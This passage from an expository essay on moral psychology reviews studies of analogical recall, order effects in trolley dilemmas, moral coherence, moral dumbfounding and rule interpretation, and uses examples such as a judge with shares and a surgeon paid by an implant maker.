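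It is less certain how strongly surface features dominate recall. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Holyoak and Koh varied the tumour problem and found that surface and structure affected recall about equally. The order of events may also matter. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems they couldn't solve and later showed them material containing an analogous solution. Participants noticed it without a hint and solved more of the problems. This result is more encouraging than the one for students who read the fortress story halfway through the tumour problem, and it suggests that an unsolved problem can sometimes make people alert to a solution.

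Expertise might help, but researchers disagree about how. In a 1988 study, Laura Novick gave mathematical problems to novices and experts. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, cite it as showing that experts don't have the usual bias towards surface matches. According to Gentner and colleagues, the experts often recalled superficially similar problems at first but were quicker to reject them. If Gentner and colleagues are right and the same holds in ethics, experts would be less likely to settle for a bad comparison but not necessarily more likely to think of a good one.

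People may also do better outside the laboratory. One of Gick and Holyoak's students said he had solved the tumour problem by thinking of an advertisement in which a company repaired expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers from all angles, fusing the broken filament without disturbing the glass. The advertisement matches the structure of the problem very well, and he had been thinking about it the night before, but he had also read the fortress story, so it isn't clear which prompted him. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who sat in on molecular biologists' meetings in the 1990s, heard them use analogies regularly, mostly from within biology. They knew their subject well and had been thinking about their problems for a long time. But an observer at a meeting hears only the analogies that somebody thought of, and can't count the people who missed one, as an experimenter who has planted the fortress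 story can.

### From puzzles to moral choices

None of these experiments involved a moral question, so applying them to the man with the phone means assuming that a result about problem solving extends to moral cases. Recall may be worse in moral cases, because a student with an unsolved puzzle knows that she is stuck and has a reason to search her memory, whereas the man doesn't think there is anything to solve. But the principle of privacy may come to mind much more easily for him, because he has used it in hundreds of situations, while the students had read about the general only once.

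In *Analogy and moral decision making*, Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009) ran two experiments with Iranian and American participants to examine how stories well known in a person's culture affect responses to new moral dilemmas. Responses differed between the two groups and between versions of a dilemma, depending on whether participants could draw on a cultural story with a similar structure.

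This is good evidence that people's moral choices depend partly on the stories available to them. The difference between the two countries is less informative about recall, since an American who has never heard an Iranian story hasn't failed to remember it. The differences between versions of a dilemma are more relevant to recall, because people from one culture presumably know much the same stories whichever version they read.

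People may also recall a case that misleads them. Blass and Forbus discuss two dilemmas in which a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. In one, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can throw a guest onto the bomb. People generally accept throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest. The cases look so alike that someone who has already judged one will probably think of it when they encounter the other, and may give the same verdict.

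Blass and Forbus built a computer model of moral judgement that uses MAC/FAC to recall earlier cases. They tested it on four easily confused pairs of dilemmas like this one and counted the majority's verdict as correct. The model did as well when it searched generalisations built from several solved dilemmas as when it compared the new dilemma with every stored one. This shows how a system could avoid the problem, though not that people do.

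### The judge and the doctor

Suppose Ruth reads about a judge who is about to hear a case involving a company she owns shares in. Ruth immediately thinks the judge should step aside. The judge may be honest, but she has a financial stake in a decision she is supposed to make on its merits, and nobody else can tell whether it has influenced her. A month later, Ruth sees a surgeon about her knee. He recommends an implant and mentions that he gives paid talks for the company that makes it. Ruth asks how long the recovery takes and doesn't notice that the same concern applies to him.

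The surgeon, like the judge, has a stake in a decision he is supposed to make for someone else's benefit, and Ruth can't check his reasons any better than she could check the judge's. (She might still reasonably choose the implant, just as a judge with shares might reach the right verdict.) But the consulting room doesn't look like a court. If surface features mostly drive recall, the appointment will remind Ruth of other appointments rather than of the judge, and she will think about pain and waiting lists.

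If recall is the problem, a hint as small as "Remember that judge?" should be enough. The hint doesn't mention surgeons, so if Ruth now sees the conflict of interest, she must have worked out the rest herself. She might instead answer that judges have to be neutral while doctors are supposed to be on your side. In that case she has recalled the judge but either failed to match the two cases or found a difference that she thinks matters. Or she might say she only minded about the judge because courts should look dignified, which would mean she never had the relevant reason. Asking "Do you think he's biased?" would be a poor test because it gives her the conclusion.

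An experiment on this could copy Gick and Holyoak's three groups, but it would need an extra check. A vague hint can easily lead people to say that a surgeon has done something wrong, whereas it can't by itself give anyone the idea of converging rays. Some participants should therefore read about a surgeon who takes no money from the company. If the hint works by reminding people of the principle, it should change their view of the paid surgeon but not of the unpaid one. If they become more critical of both, the hint has only made them suspicious.

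Researchers call it a failure of moral awareness when someone makes a decision without considering its moral side, and they often attribute it to a lack of motivation. An abstract on World Wide, an online listing of academic talks, suggests that some of these failures happen because the person is a novice. Ruth, for example, may care about conflicts of interest as much as anyone, but know about them the way a first-year student knows statistics, able to use the right method only when the question comes at the end of the right chapter. If so, urging her to care more would help less than improving her knowledge, an approach that Kim and Loewenstein have tested in training experiments.

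The abstract claims only that research on analogical transfer is consistent with this idea, which seems about right given how little of that research concerns ethics. The idea also fits Ruth's case better than her surgeon's. The company pays him and he would rather not think about judges, so his motives may affect what comes to mind. If he bristles when someone mentions the judge, it may be because he had already thought of her.

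## Matching one moral case to another

Asking Ruth "Remember that judge?" brings both cases to mind, but she still has to work out how the surgeon's case corresponds to the judge's. The surgeon corresponds to the judge, his speaking fees to the judge's shares, and Ruth to the people whose case the judge is hearing. Psychologists call this matching alignment. Once Ruth has aligned the cases, she can apply a belief about the judge's case to the surgeon's, such as that people with a stake in a decision shouldn't make it.

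Not everything about the judge's case applies to the surgeon's. A judge can step aside because another judge will take the case, but a surgeon who steps aside may just leave Ruth with a bad knee, and a second opinion would probably help her more. Ruth might also reason from the surgeon back to the judge. She likes her surgeon, and she could decide that if his fees are harmless, she was too hard on the judge.

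To find out when a judgement passes from one case to another, psychologists have mostly used two stories about a runaway trolley.

### The switch and the footbridge

The switch and footbridge cases come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge next to a heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him in front of the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although both actions kill one person and save five.

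The order in which people consider the cases affects their answers. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, asked people online to rate whether the bystander should act, from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly). Their trolley threatened three people instead of five. Among the 172 participants they analysed, approval of diverting averaged 4.40 when that case came first and 3.51 when it came after the footbridge. Approval of pushing was about the same in either position (2.40 and 2.45).

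A wish to be consistent doesn't explain this on its own, because someone who has just approved of diverting the trolley has as much reason to be consistent as someone who has just disapproved of pushing the man.

### Why the influence runs one way

Wiegmann and Waldmann's explanation starts with each case's causal structure, the chain of causes and effects that leads from the bystander's act to who lives and who dies. Diverting the trolley saves the three people and, as a separate effect, kills the one. If the trolley broke down just after the turn, the one would survive and the three would still be safe. The footbridge case has a single chain, in which the push kills the man and his body stops the trolley. If the trolley missed him, pushing him would save nobody.

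This limits how people can see each act. In the switch case, they can concentrate on the path from the lever to the survivors and see a rescue, or on the path from the lever to the death and see a killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann call such a case ambiguous. The footbridge case is unambiguous because people can't think about the rescue without also thinking about the killing that leads to it, though they can think about the killing alone.

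The theory also uses each case's default evaluation, which is what people generally think of it when they meet it alone or first. By default, people see the switch case mainly as a rescue and the footbridge case mainly as a killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann take these defaults as given and leave it to other theories to explain them. They then predict that judging one case will change the judgement of the next if two conditions hold:

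1. People can pick out, by itself in the second case, the path that stood out in the first.
2. The default evaluations of the two cases clearly differ, so that the second has room to move.

Suppose someone considers the footbridge case first, so that the path from the act to the death stands out. They can then pick out a similar path in the switch case, where it is separate from the rescue, and the diversion starts to look like a killing. If they instead consider the switch case first, so that the path from the act to the rescue stands out, they find no match in the footbridge case, because the only path to the rescue there goes through the man's death. Their view of pushing him therefore stays the same.

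To test the theory on other pairs, Wiegmann and Waldmann devised a case we can call the rescue push. A bystander shoves three people off the track, and the trolley runs on and kills someone further along. If the three had stayed on the track, their bodies would have stopped the trolley before it reached that person. This is also a single chain, but the rescue comes before the death, and people approve of the push. The theory predicts that the rescue push will make people slightly more favourable to diverting the trolley, which they already approve of. It also predicts that the rescue push and the footbridge won't affect each other, even though people rate them very differently.

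| Case people rated | Average when it came first | Average when it came second | Case before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 | Footbridge |
| Footbridge | 2.40 | 2.45 | Switch |
| Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 | Rescue push |
| Rescue push | 4.87 | 4.75 | Switch |
| Footbridge | 2.08 | 2.20 | Rescue push |
| Rescue push | 4.27 | 4.34 | Footbridge |

The results fit, although the rise from 4.28 to 4.69 is weak evidence because it was statistically significant only on a test for a change in the predicted direction. The last two rows are stronger evidence. In both cases the bystander pushes people, one person dies and three live, and the pictures were almost identical. If people matched cases by general resemblance, these two should have influenced each other.

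Trolley cases might be unusual, so Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote three more stories, each in two versions. In one story, poisonous gas is about to kill three hospital patients. In the side-effect version, someone can redirect the gas into another patient's room. In the means version, someone can drag in a patient whose rare blood allows him to absorb the gas through his skin. The other two stories, about a burning house and a shark, are also unrealistic. Each participant judged one side-effect version and one means version, from either the same story or different ones. Approval of the side-effect versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when a means version came first, while approval of the means versions hardly changed (2.60 and 2.69).

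The setting mattered little. On average, approval of the side-effect versions fell by 0.55 points when both versions came from the same story and by 0.54 points when they came from different stories.

Unfamiliar characters made a story much harder to recall in the experiments by Gentner and colleagues. Here, replacing gas with a shark made no difference, presumably because participants read the second case straight after the first and didn't have to search their memory for it.

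Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a rival explanation, that people change their minds only where they are unsure and are surer about the footbridge. They raised the number of people in danger to 1,000. Approval of pushing rose to 3.08, near the middle of the scale, and approval of diverting rose to 4.94, so on that explanation pushing should now have been the easier judgement to shift. But approval of pushing still didn't change reliably after the switch case (3.37), while approval of diverting fell to 3.66 after the footbridge.

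Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found order effects even among professional philosophers. They suggest that emotion strengthens the verdict on the footbridge case, and that people who want to treat acts with the same outcome alike then let the stronger verdict override the weaker one. If so, the footbridge case should also have lowered approval of the rescue push, which has the same outcome, but it didn't.

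In a final experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people directly whether each act was killing or saving, on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Diverting the trolley averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after the footbridge case, a shift from the saving half of the scale to the killing half. Pushing the man averaged about 2.5 in either order. This is good evidence that the footbridge case changed how people saw the diversion, and didn't just make them more cautious about approving of anything.

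All these cases involve physical harm, and nearly everyone in them is about to die. Wiegmann and Waldmann warn that other kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge of what people believe and want, may matter more in cases of lying or cheating. The same could easily be true of diaries and speaking fees. Wiegmann and Waldmann also didn't vary the time between the two cases, so a judgement that carries over within a minute might not do so after a month.

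Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, used more ordinary events. In one, Steve puts a box of tins on a shelf above his colleague Nathan. The versions differ in whether Steve expects the shelf to break and whether it does. Thirty-seven students gave people like Steve between 0 and 6 punishment tokens, and whatever they read last had a real but very small extra influence on their judgments. When the person intended harm, they gave 3.86 tokens on average if the intention came last and 3.74 if the outcome did. When nobody got hurt, they gave 1.69 tokens if that fact came last and 1.86 if it came earlier.

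In their second experiment, Leloup and her colleagues asked how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved. The order of the questions affected answers about punishment but not about wrongness. They think this is because punishment is the more ambiguous question, since people consider both the intention and the outcome. The result supports the idea that ambiguous judgements are easier to shift, but it is weaker evidence about how people match cases, because one kind of question affected answers to another, rather than one case affecting judgements of another.

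### Changing the principle instead

When a principle conflicts with a verdict on a new case, a person can keep the verdict and change the principle. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell allowed for this in a 2016 theory they called deontological coherence ("deontological" refers to rights and duties). On their account, someone's principles, factual beliefs, feelings and verdicts form a network in which some items support each other and others conflict. People adjust the items together until they fit reasonably well, so principles and verdicts can change each other, and a verdict can even change what someone believes about the facts.

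Suppose Ruth believes that a judge with a stake in a case should step aside, that her surgeon is in the same position as the judge, and that her surgeon has done nothing questionable. She can't comfortably believe all three. For simplicity, suppose she gives up the belief she holds least firmly, measured on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| Ruth's situation | Judge should step aside | Cases are alike | Surgeon is fine | What she gives up |
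|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has just thought of the judge | 6 | 3 | 5 | The likeness |
| A friend takes her through the parallels | 6 | 8 | 5 | Her view of the surgeon |
| She then learns that he once saved her mother's life | 6 | 8 | 9 | Her view of the judge |

Ruth carries the principle into the new case only in the second row. In the third she is just as consistent, but she has abandoned a good principle out of gratitude. The table simplifies Holyoak and Powell's theory, in which several beliefs can shift a little at once. For example, Ruth might also start to think that the fees are probably small.

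Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon had observed shifts like these in a 1999 study of an invented libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. One disputed point was whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. After participants reached a verdict, their opinions on the separate points, including that analogy, had shifted to support it. Someone who says that two cases are different may therefore have concluded this partly because it suited their verdict.

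Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes*, see moral judgement as highly susceptible to this kind of motivated reasoning. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard the process itself as adaptive. They think it produces bias when incorrect or overweighted items dominate the network, as the surgeon's kindness to her mother does in Ruth's case.

### One counterexample

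Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether a single case could weaken people's belief in a general principle. The principle was that when lives are at stake, people should always use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as they can. Most people agree with it quite strongly. But nearly everyone also thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even though this would save the most lives.

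In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories. One group's last story was about the transplant, which the other group never saw. Everyone then used a slider to show how far they agreed with six statements, including the principle. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember an earlier answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again among other statements. Those who had read about the transplant agreed with the principle less than the others, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation at first and 0.6 after the delay.

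People may have changed their answers only because they were asked about the principle right after reading the story. To test this, Horne and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 117 people remaining after dropouts and exclusions, and asked some participants about the principle only in the later session. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read about the transplant agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had. If the story had no effect, that chance would be about 50%.

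| When people rated the principle | Chance of stronger agreement without the transplant story |
|---|---|
| Straight after the stories | 82% |
| Again about six hours later | 80% |
| Only about six hours later | 67% |

The last figure suggests that people revised the principle without prompting. Horne and colleagues doubt that participants remembered the transplant story when they rated the principle hours later, because people rarely recall a relevant story unaided. They think the change happened when participants first read the story. But a story about killing a patient for his organs is probably more memorable than most, so participants may have remembered it.

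About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment didn't return for the second session. Those who returned had given similar answers to the others in the first session, but this is only partly reassuring with such small groups. The wording of the principle is also a problem because, as Horne and colleagues acknowledge, some people may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". Those people may have realized what the sentence implied only when they read the transplant story, and so learned that they had never held the principle in its full form.

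This matters for anyone who tries to correct under-extension by pointing out an inconsistency. The boy who reads his brother's messages might conclude that he shouldn't have, or that diaries aren't so private after all. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with strong convictions may instead deny that the principle fits the case, especially if they have expressed those convictions publicly.

### Making a neutral act seem wrong

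Campaigners often use analogies to persuade people that an act they consider harmless is wrong. Wiegmann and Waldmann describe a cinema advertisement with the message that viewers wouldn't steal a car or a television, and that downloading pirated films is stealing. Pedersen, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moralisation By Analogy* that this kind of reasoning can lead people to condemn a normally neutral act.

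The preprint *Moralization by Analogy* reports two studies, with 292 and 234 participants. Participants judged neutral acts, each paired with an immoral act that was either analogous or unrelated. The analogy made the neutral act seem more immoral only when people considered the two acts comparable and thought the paired act was highly immoral. When people thought the analogy was poor, they judged the neutral act less harshly than people who had seen an unrelated comparison.

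A viewer who thinks copying a film is nothing like taking a car, because the owner still has the film, may therefore leave the cinema more relaxed about piracy. The results fit the idea that people transfer a judgement when they can match the relations in the two cases. But comparability depended on what people thought of the analogy, so their existing judgement of the act could also have affected how comparable the cases seemed. Someone who already disapproves of an act may find the comparison more convincing, as Holyoak and Powell's theory would suggest.

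The studies also don't show that people should have made the transfer. If the neutral act is harmless, people persuaded by the analogy have extended the moral judgment too far.

### When two cases count as the same

The trolley experiments raise the same difficulty. People who become less willing to divert the trolley after considering the footbridge case may have realised that diverting it also kills someone. Or they may have applied a judgement about using a man's body to a case that doesn't involve using anyone's body. Whether their change of mind is good reasoning or over-extension depends on whether the two cases differ in a way that matters morally.

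Some philosophers think the trolley and footbridge cases don't differ morally. Peter Singer has argued that people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because violence at close quarters provokes a strong emotional response, but that the closeness has no moral importance of its own. On this view, people who would divert the trolley but not push the man have a gap in their moral understanding, because they fail to carry over the reason that five deaths are worse than one.

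To establish this, Singer's side would need to show that people accept saving more lives as the deciding reason in the switch case, not just as one of several. People's strong agreement with Horne and colleagues' principle is some evidence for that, but their agreement weakened after a single story. Singer's side would also need to show that the verdict on the footbridge depends on something irrelevant. Wiegmann and Waldmann's results make this harder to show, because people approved of the rescue push and so can't object to pushing in general. However, the rescue push saves the people who are pushed. In the means versions of the other stories, someone shoots, grabs or drags the victim, so these stories don't show whether people object to using a person or to treating him violently.

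Treating the cases alike also would not tell us what to do in them. Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley either.

Other philosophers reply that the footbridge case involves using a person as a means, while the death in the switch case is a side effect. If that difference matters, people who judge the two cases differently may understand them perfectly well. A study described in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) gives this view some support. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This would be surprising if people followed norms only because they hadn't stopped to think, though participants may have spent the time looking for reasons to support their first reaction.

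Those who defend the distinction between means and side effects have to show that it is a good reason to treat the cases differently and that it gives acceptable answers elsewhere, not only that people respond to it. In Thomson's loop case, a well-known test, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. His death is now a means of saving them, but Thomson found it hard to believe that an extra piece of track could make diverting the trolley wrong.

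The order effect is a problem for this side too. Someone who firmly believes that only the footbridge case involves using a person has no reason to think worse of diverting the trolley after considering the footbridge case. Yet average approval of diverting the trolley fell by 0.89 points on a six-point scale. Many participants evidently didn't have a settled view of the difference between the cases, even if their first verdicts were consistent with it.

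Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, make a more general objection. They hold that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. That something would be fun is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment is no reason to torture. If they are right, showing that the same consideration is present in two cases doesn't establish that it should lead to the same verdict in both.

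But a particularist still needs to say what changes the reason's force in the new case. Otherwise the boy could excuse himself by saying that privacy just doesn't count on phones. In the sickroom, his sister's permission explains why her privacy no longer counts against reading the diary, but he has no comparable explanation for his brother's phone.

We can check a proposed difference by trying it on a third case. If Ruth says that the surgeon's fees don't matter because doctors are supposed to be on your side, we can ask her about a financial adviser who earns commission on the pension he recommends. He is supposed to be on her side too. If she objects to his commission, she needs a better explanation of why she trusts the surgeon.

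## When the reason is missing or cannot be stated

Ruth may look for that better explanation and not find one. She still trusts the surgeon and thinks the judge should step aside, but when someone asks what is wrong with a judge owning shares in the company, she can only say that judges aren't supposed to. She may have a reason she can't put into words, or she may never have had one and just picked up from the news that judges in this position step aside.

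If Ruth never had a reason, she has nothing to carry over to the surgeon. She can't tell from "This judge should step aside" whether the same goes for all public officials, for everyone who decides on other people's behalf, or just for judges. She could guess from surface features, and sometimes she would be right. But reminding her of the judge or taking her through the parallels wouldn't help much, because she doesn't know which parallels the verdict depends on. In Hills's terms, she would know that the judge should step aside without understanding why.

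To find people in this position, psychologists have asked them to defend a verdict and then challenged every reason they gave.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again. The researchers wrote the story so that the usual objections wouldn't apply, and included contraception to address concerns about inbreeding. If a student said that the pair would get hurt, the interviewer replied that no harm had been done.

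At first, 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end of the interview 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Stanley (2019) mentions similar effects with other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

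In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some of the students seemed flustered when they couldn't find a reason, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said it was just wrong. He took this to mean that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are separate processes. A set of online course notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, quotes a description of a follow-up experiment in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. Those participants were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. If the verdicts had depended on finding reasons, making reasons harder to find should have weakened them.

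This conclusion rested on very little data. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study with a final sample of 30, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. His own seven experiments, several of which also used a distracting task, gave only weak support to the possible explanations they tested. However, the course notes cite later work by his group as further evidence that distraction matters.

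### Whether the reasons were really missing

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most people who condemn the siblings have a good reason: they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate its claims from 0 (not believable) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83. The claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer averaged 25, and the claim that no one would face bad consequences averaged 20.

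Royzman and his colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen seemed dumbfounded, because they chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. But all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most explained that they had felt pressured to answer as if there were no harm, or had assumed they had to.

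Some students had given up reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Twelve had said at the start that the siblings' behaviour *could* have harmed them emotionally. A risk to the siblings' relationship doesn't disappear because things turned out well, just as someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still been reckless. Yet most of the students who gave reasons of this sort dropped at least one.

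To get a stricter estimate, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks and looked for those who had no reason to object. These students had to believe that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody gets hurt. Fourteen students qualified, and four of them had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her view of harmless norm-breaking, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. This left one student of the original 53 who was dumbfounded.

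In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that accepting a reason someone else offers doesn't show that it was your own reason. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", even though the crowd wasn't why he said no.

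They therefore asked people to explain their verdict in their own words straight after reading the story. Later, participants read counter-arguments and chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. They also answered Royzman's questions about two possible reasons, harm and the view that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. The table shows how many people said it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason, first among all participants and then after McHugh and colleagues excluded those who seemed to have one.

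| People included | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Only those who accepted neither reason when asked | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Also those who accepted a reason but hadn't given it themselves | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

The second row uses Royzman's test, and dumbfounding still appeared in the larger samples. There is also good evidence that the test excludes too many people. Across the three studies, 183 participants said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, but 98 of them had accepted one of the two reasons for thinking it *was* wrong, so the reason they accepted wasn't determining their verdict.

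McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied the idea of harm consistently by asking about boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and any activity that could harm one of the two people taking part. In the second study, only one person out of 111 answered all three consistently. This is a harsh test, because someone can worry about harm without thinking that every risky activity is wrong. The siblings consented, just as boxers do, so consent doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a broken nose is quite different from a damaged family. A relevant difference like that would mean that most of these people hadn't failed to carry over a principle.

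Participants who answered the general question first judged risky activities more harshly than those who had already thought about boxing or rugby. They seem to have accepted a broad principle until they thought of an exception, much like the participants who read about the transplant surgeon.

Royzman and colleagues have shown that Haidt's interviews couldn't distinguish a missing reason from one that a student had politely withdrawn, so the original figures almost certainly exaggerate dumbfounding. But McHugh and colleagues have shown that a minority of people, perhaps between a tenth and a fifth, condemn the siblings while admitting that they can't say why. All these figures concern a single very unusual story. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when they had to justify their judgement of a person who committed a harmless but offensive act than when they had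 to justify their judgement of the act itself. Some people who seem to have no reason may therefore have one for judging the person, but have been asked about the act.

Another problem with Royzman's second reason, "It breaks an established moral norm," is that it doesn't apply to new cases that have no established norm, even if it justifies condemning Julie and Mark. The boy who leaves the diary alone because reading it isn't allowed has a reason of this kind, and it doesn't cover phones if nobody has mentioned them.

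### Principles that people follow without stating them

Being unable to state a reason doesn't prove that someone is judging at random. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested this in 2006 with three principles about harm:

- Harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act.
- Harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect.
- Harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without contact.

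In one study, people read pairs of stories that differed in one feature: whether harm came from acting or failing to act, whether it involved physical contact, or whether it was a means or a side effect. Their verdicts followed all three distinctions. When people who judged the two stories differently were asked why, they generally mentioned the difference between acting and failing to act, and physical contact, but not the difference between a means and a side effect. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) write in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that findings that people can't explain many of their strong moral convictions are a central motivation for the view that moral judgement is rapid and unconscious.

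People can use a principle well without being able to state it. People who grew up speaking English can form the plural of a word they have never heard, but few could explain when the ending sounds like an *s* and when it sounds like a *z*. If moral principles work like that, being able to state them may matter less than philosophers tend to think.

But a speaker meets thousands of new words, and other people correct her mistakes. The distinction between a means and a side effect has mostly been tested with scenarios in which people face trolleys, gas or sharks. A manager who humiliates one employee in a meeting to frighten the others into arriving on time is using him as a means. If another manager reads out next week's rota and an employee is embarrassed because everyone can see that he has fewer shifts, his embarrassment is a side effect. Someone whose unstated principle covers only bodily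 harm might think the two managers equally tactless.

If he could state the principle, he could at least ask whether the first manager was using her employee. He could also ask whether the principle is any good. It is hard to criticise a principle you don't know you have, but once people notice that they object more to harm by touch, they can ask, as Singer does, whether touch should matter so much. Even if he could state the principle, he might not think of it in the meeting, just as spelling out the lesson of the fortress story didn't ensure that students used it.

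### Sorting acts by habit

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, offer an explanation of how people can have firm verdicts without reasons. On their account, judging that something is wrong is like judging that something is a fruit. People learn to put acts into the category "morally wrong" by seeing others do so and doing it themselves, and with practice the categorizing becomes automatic.

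They compare this to packing. Nobody uses the category "things to pack in a suitcase" every day, but a frequent traveller can form it quickly because she has done it so often. Each time she packs a toothbrush, she gets slightly better at treating it as something to pack, without needing a definition of what belongs in a suitcase.

Moral categories can become broader in the same way. A child learns that hitting people is wrong and that kicking people is wrong, and may come to group both as hurting people. If she also learns not to hurt animals, she may form the still broader category of inflicting harm. McHugh and colleagues think that she is still sorting cases, and that an observer who says she follows a principle against harm is only describing the result.

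One explanation of dumbfounding is based on how people learn about taboos. People often argue about lying or stealing, so they hear reasons for and against. They rarely discuss incest, and usually just call it wrong and change the subject. For example, a Scottish committee on public petitions dismissed a request to legalise it without any discussion. As a result, people hold a very stable verdict but have little practice defending it. They have similar trouble outside morality. In one line of research, participants struggled to explain why they thought an imaginary creature was or wasn't a cat.

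This account could explain both of the boy's original mistakes. He has often heard that reading his sister's diary is wrong but has never heard anyone say so about a phone, so his category includes only the diary. When his sister asks him to read the diary aloud, he responds to it out of habit. He needn't have considered her privacy in either case. His category might eventually grow to include letters and emails, but he couldn't learn from examples alone whether they belong there because they are private, because they are written or because they belong to someone else.

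Some evidence suggests that people don't derive their verdicts from a single reason. Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people condemn an act when they perceive harm in it. McHugh and colleagues checked this against the answers of the 723 people in their three studies of Julie and Mark. When they counted anyone who accepted a harm-based reason as perceiving harm, 83% fitted the theory, and the other 17% saw harm without wrong or wrong without harm. When they counted only those who mentioned harm themselves, 45% fitted. The first result is rather good for Gray's theory and the second is bad, but people don't always mention everything they have in mind, so the true figure is probably between the two.

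None of this shows that people are sorting by habit instead. McHugh and colleagues say that verdicts depend on a person's whole history of learning, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe all of it. This makes their account hard to refute, since almost any odd verdict could result from an unusual history. They also acknowledge that the account doesn't directly predict that people will distinguish a means from a side effect, though they think people could learn the distinction from others who make it. They explain the effect of the order of dilemmas by saying that the first makes some features of the second stand out. That fits the way the footbridge case affects the switch case, but it doesn't by itself explain why the switch case doesn't affect the footbridge case.

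The sickroom case is still a useful test of whether the boy is acting from habit or for a reason, because only his sister's permission has changed. If he refuses anyway, he is probably avoiding the diary out of habit rather than to protect her privacy.

### When the letter and the purpose come apart

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart posed a version of this test with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but he asked whether it also covers bicycles and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied that even a clear case depends on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the rule would forbid putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

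Researchers have since turned examples like these into experiments. In one, a visitor with dirty feet ruins Mary's carpets. To keep her house clean, Mary announces that nobody may enter wearing shoes. Participants decide whether each of four visitors broke the rule.

| Visitor | Wears shoes | Dirties the house |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in wearing dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Puts on brand-new shoes in the entrance hall | Yes | No |
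| Comes in barefoot with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Comes in barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

The first and last visitors are easy to judge. The second broke the letter of the rule without defeating its purpose, and the third did the opposite. In these experiments, both wording and purpose influenced whether people said someone had broken the rule, but wording mattered more overall.

People over-extend a moral rule only if they blame someone for breaking it when its rationale doesn't apply. The visitor in new shoes did break Mary's rule as stated, and a participant can say so while thinking the visitor did nothing wrong. Such answers therefore don't show that people usually over-extend rules.

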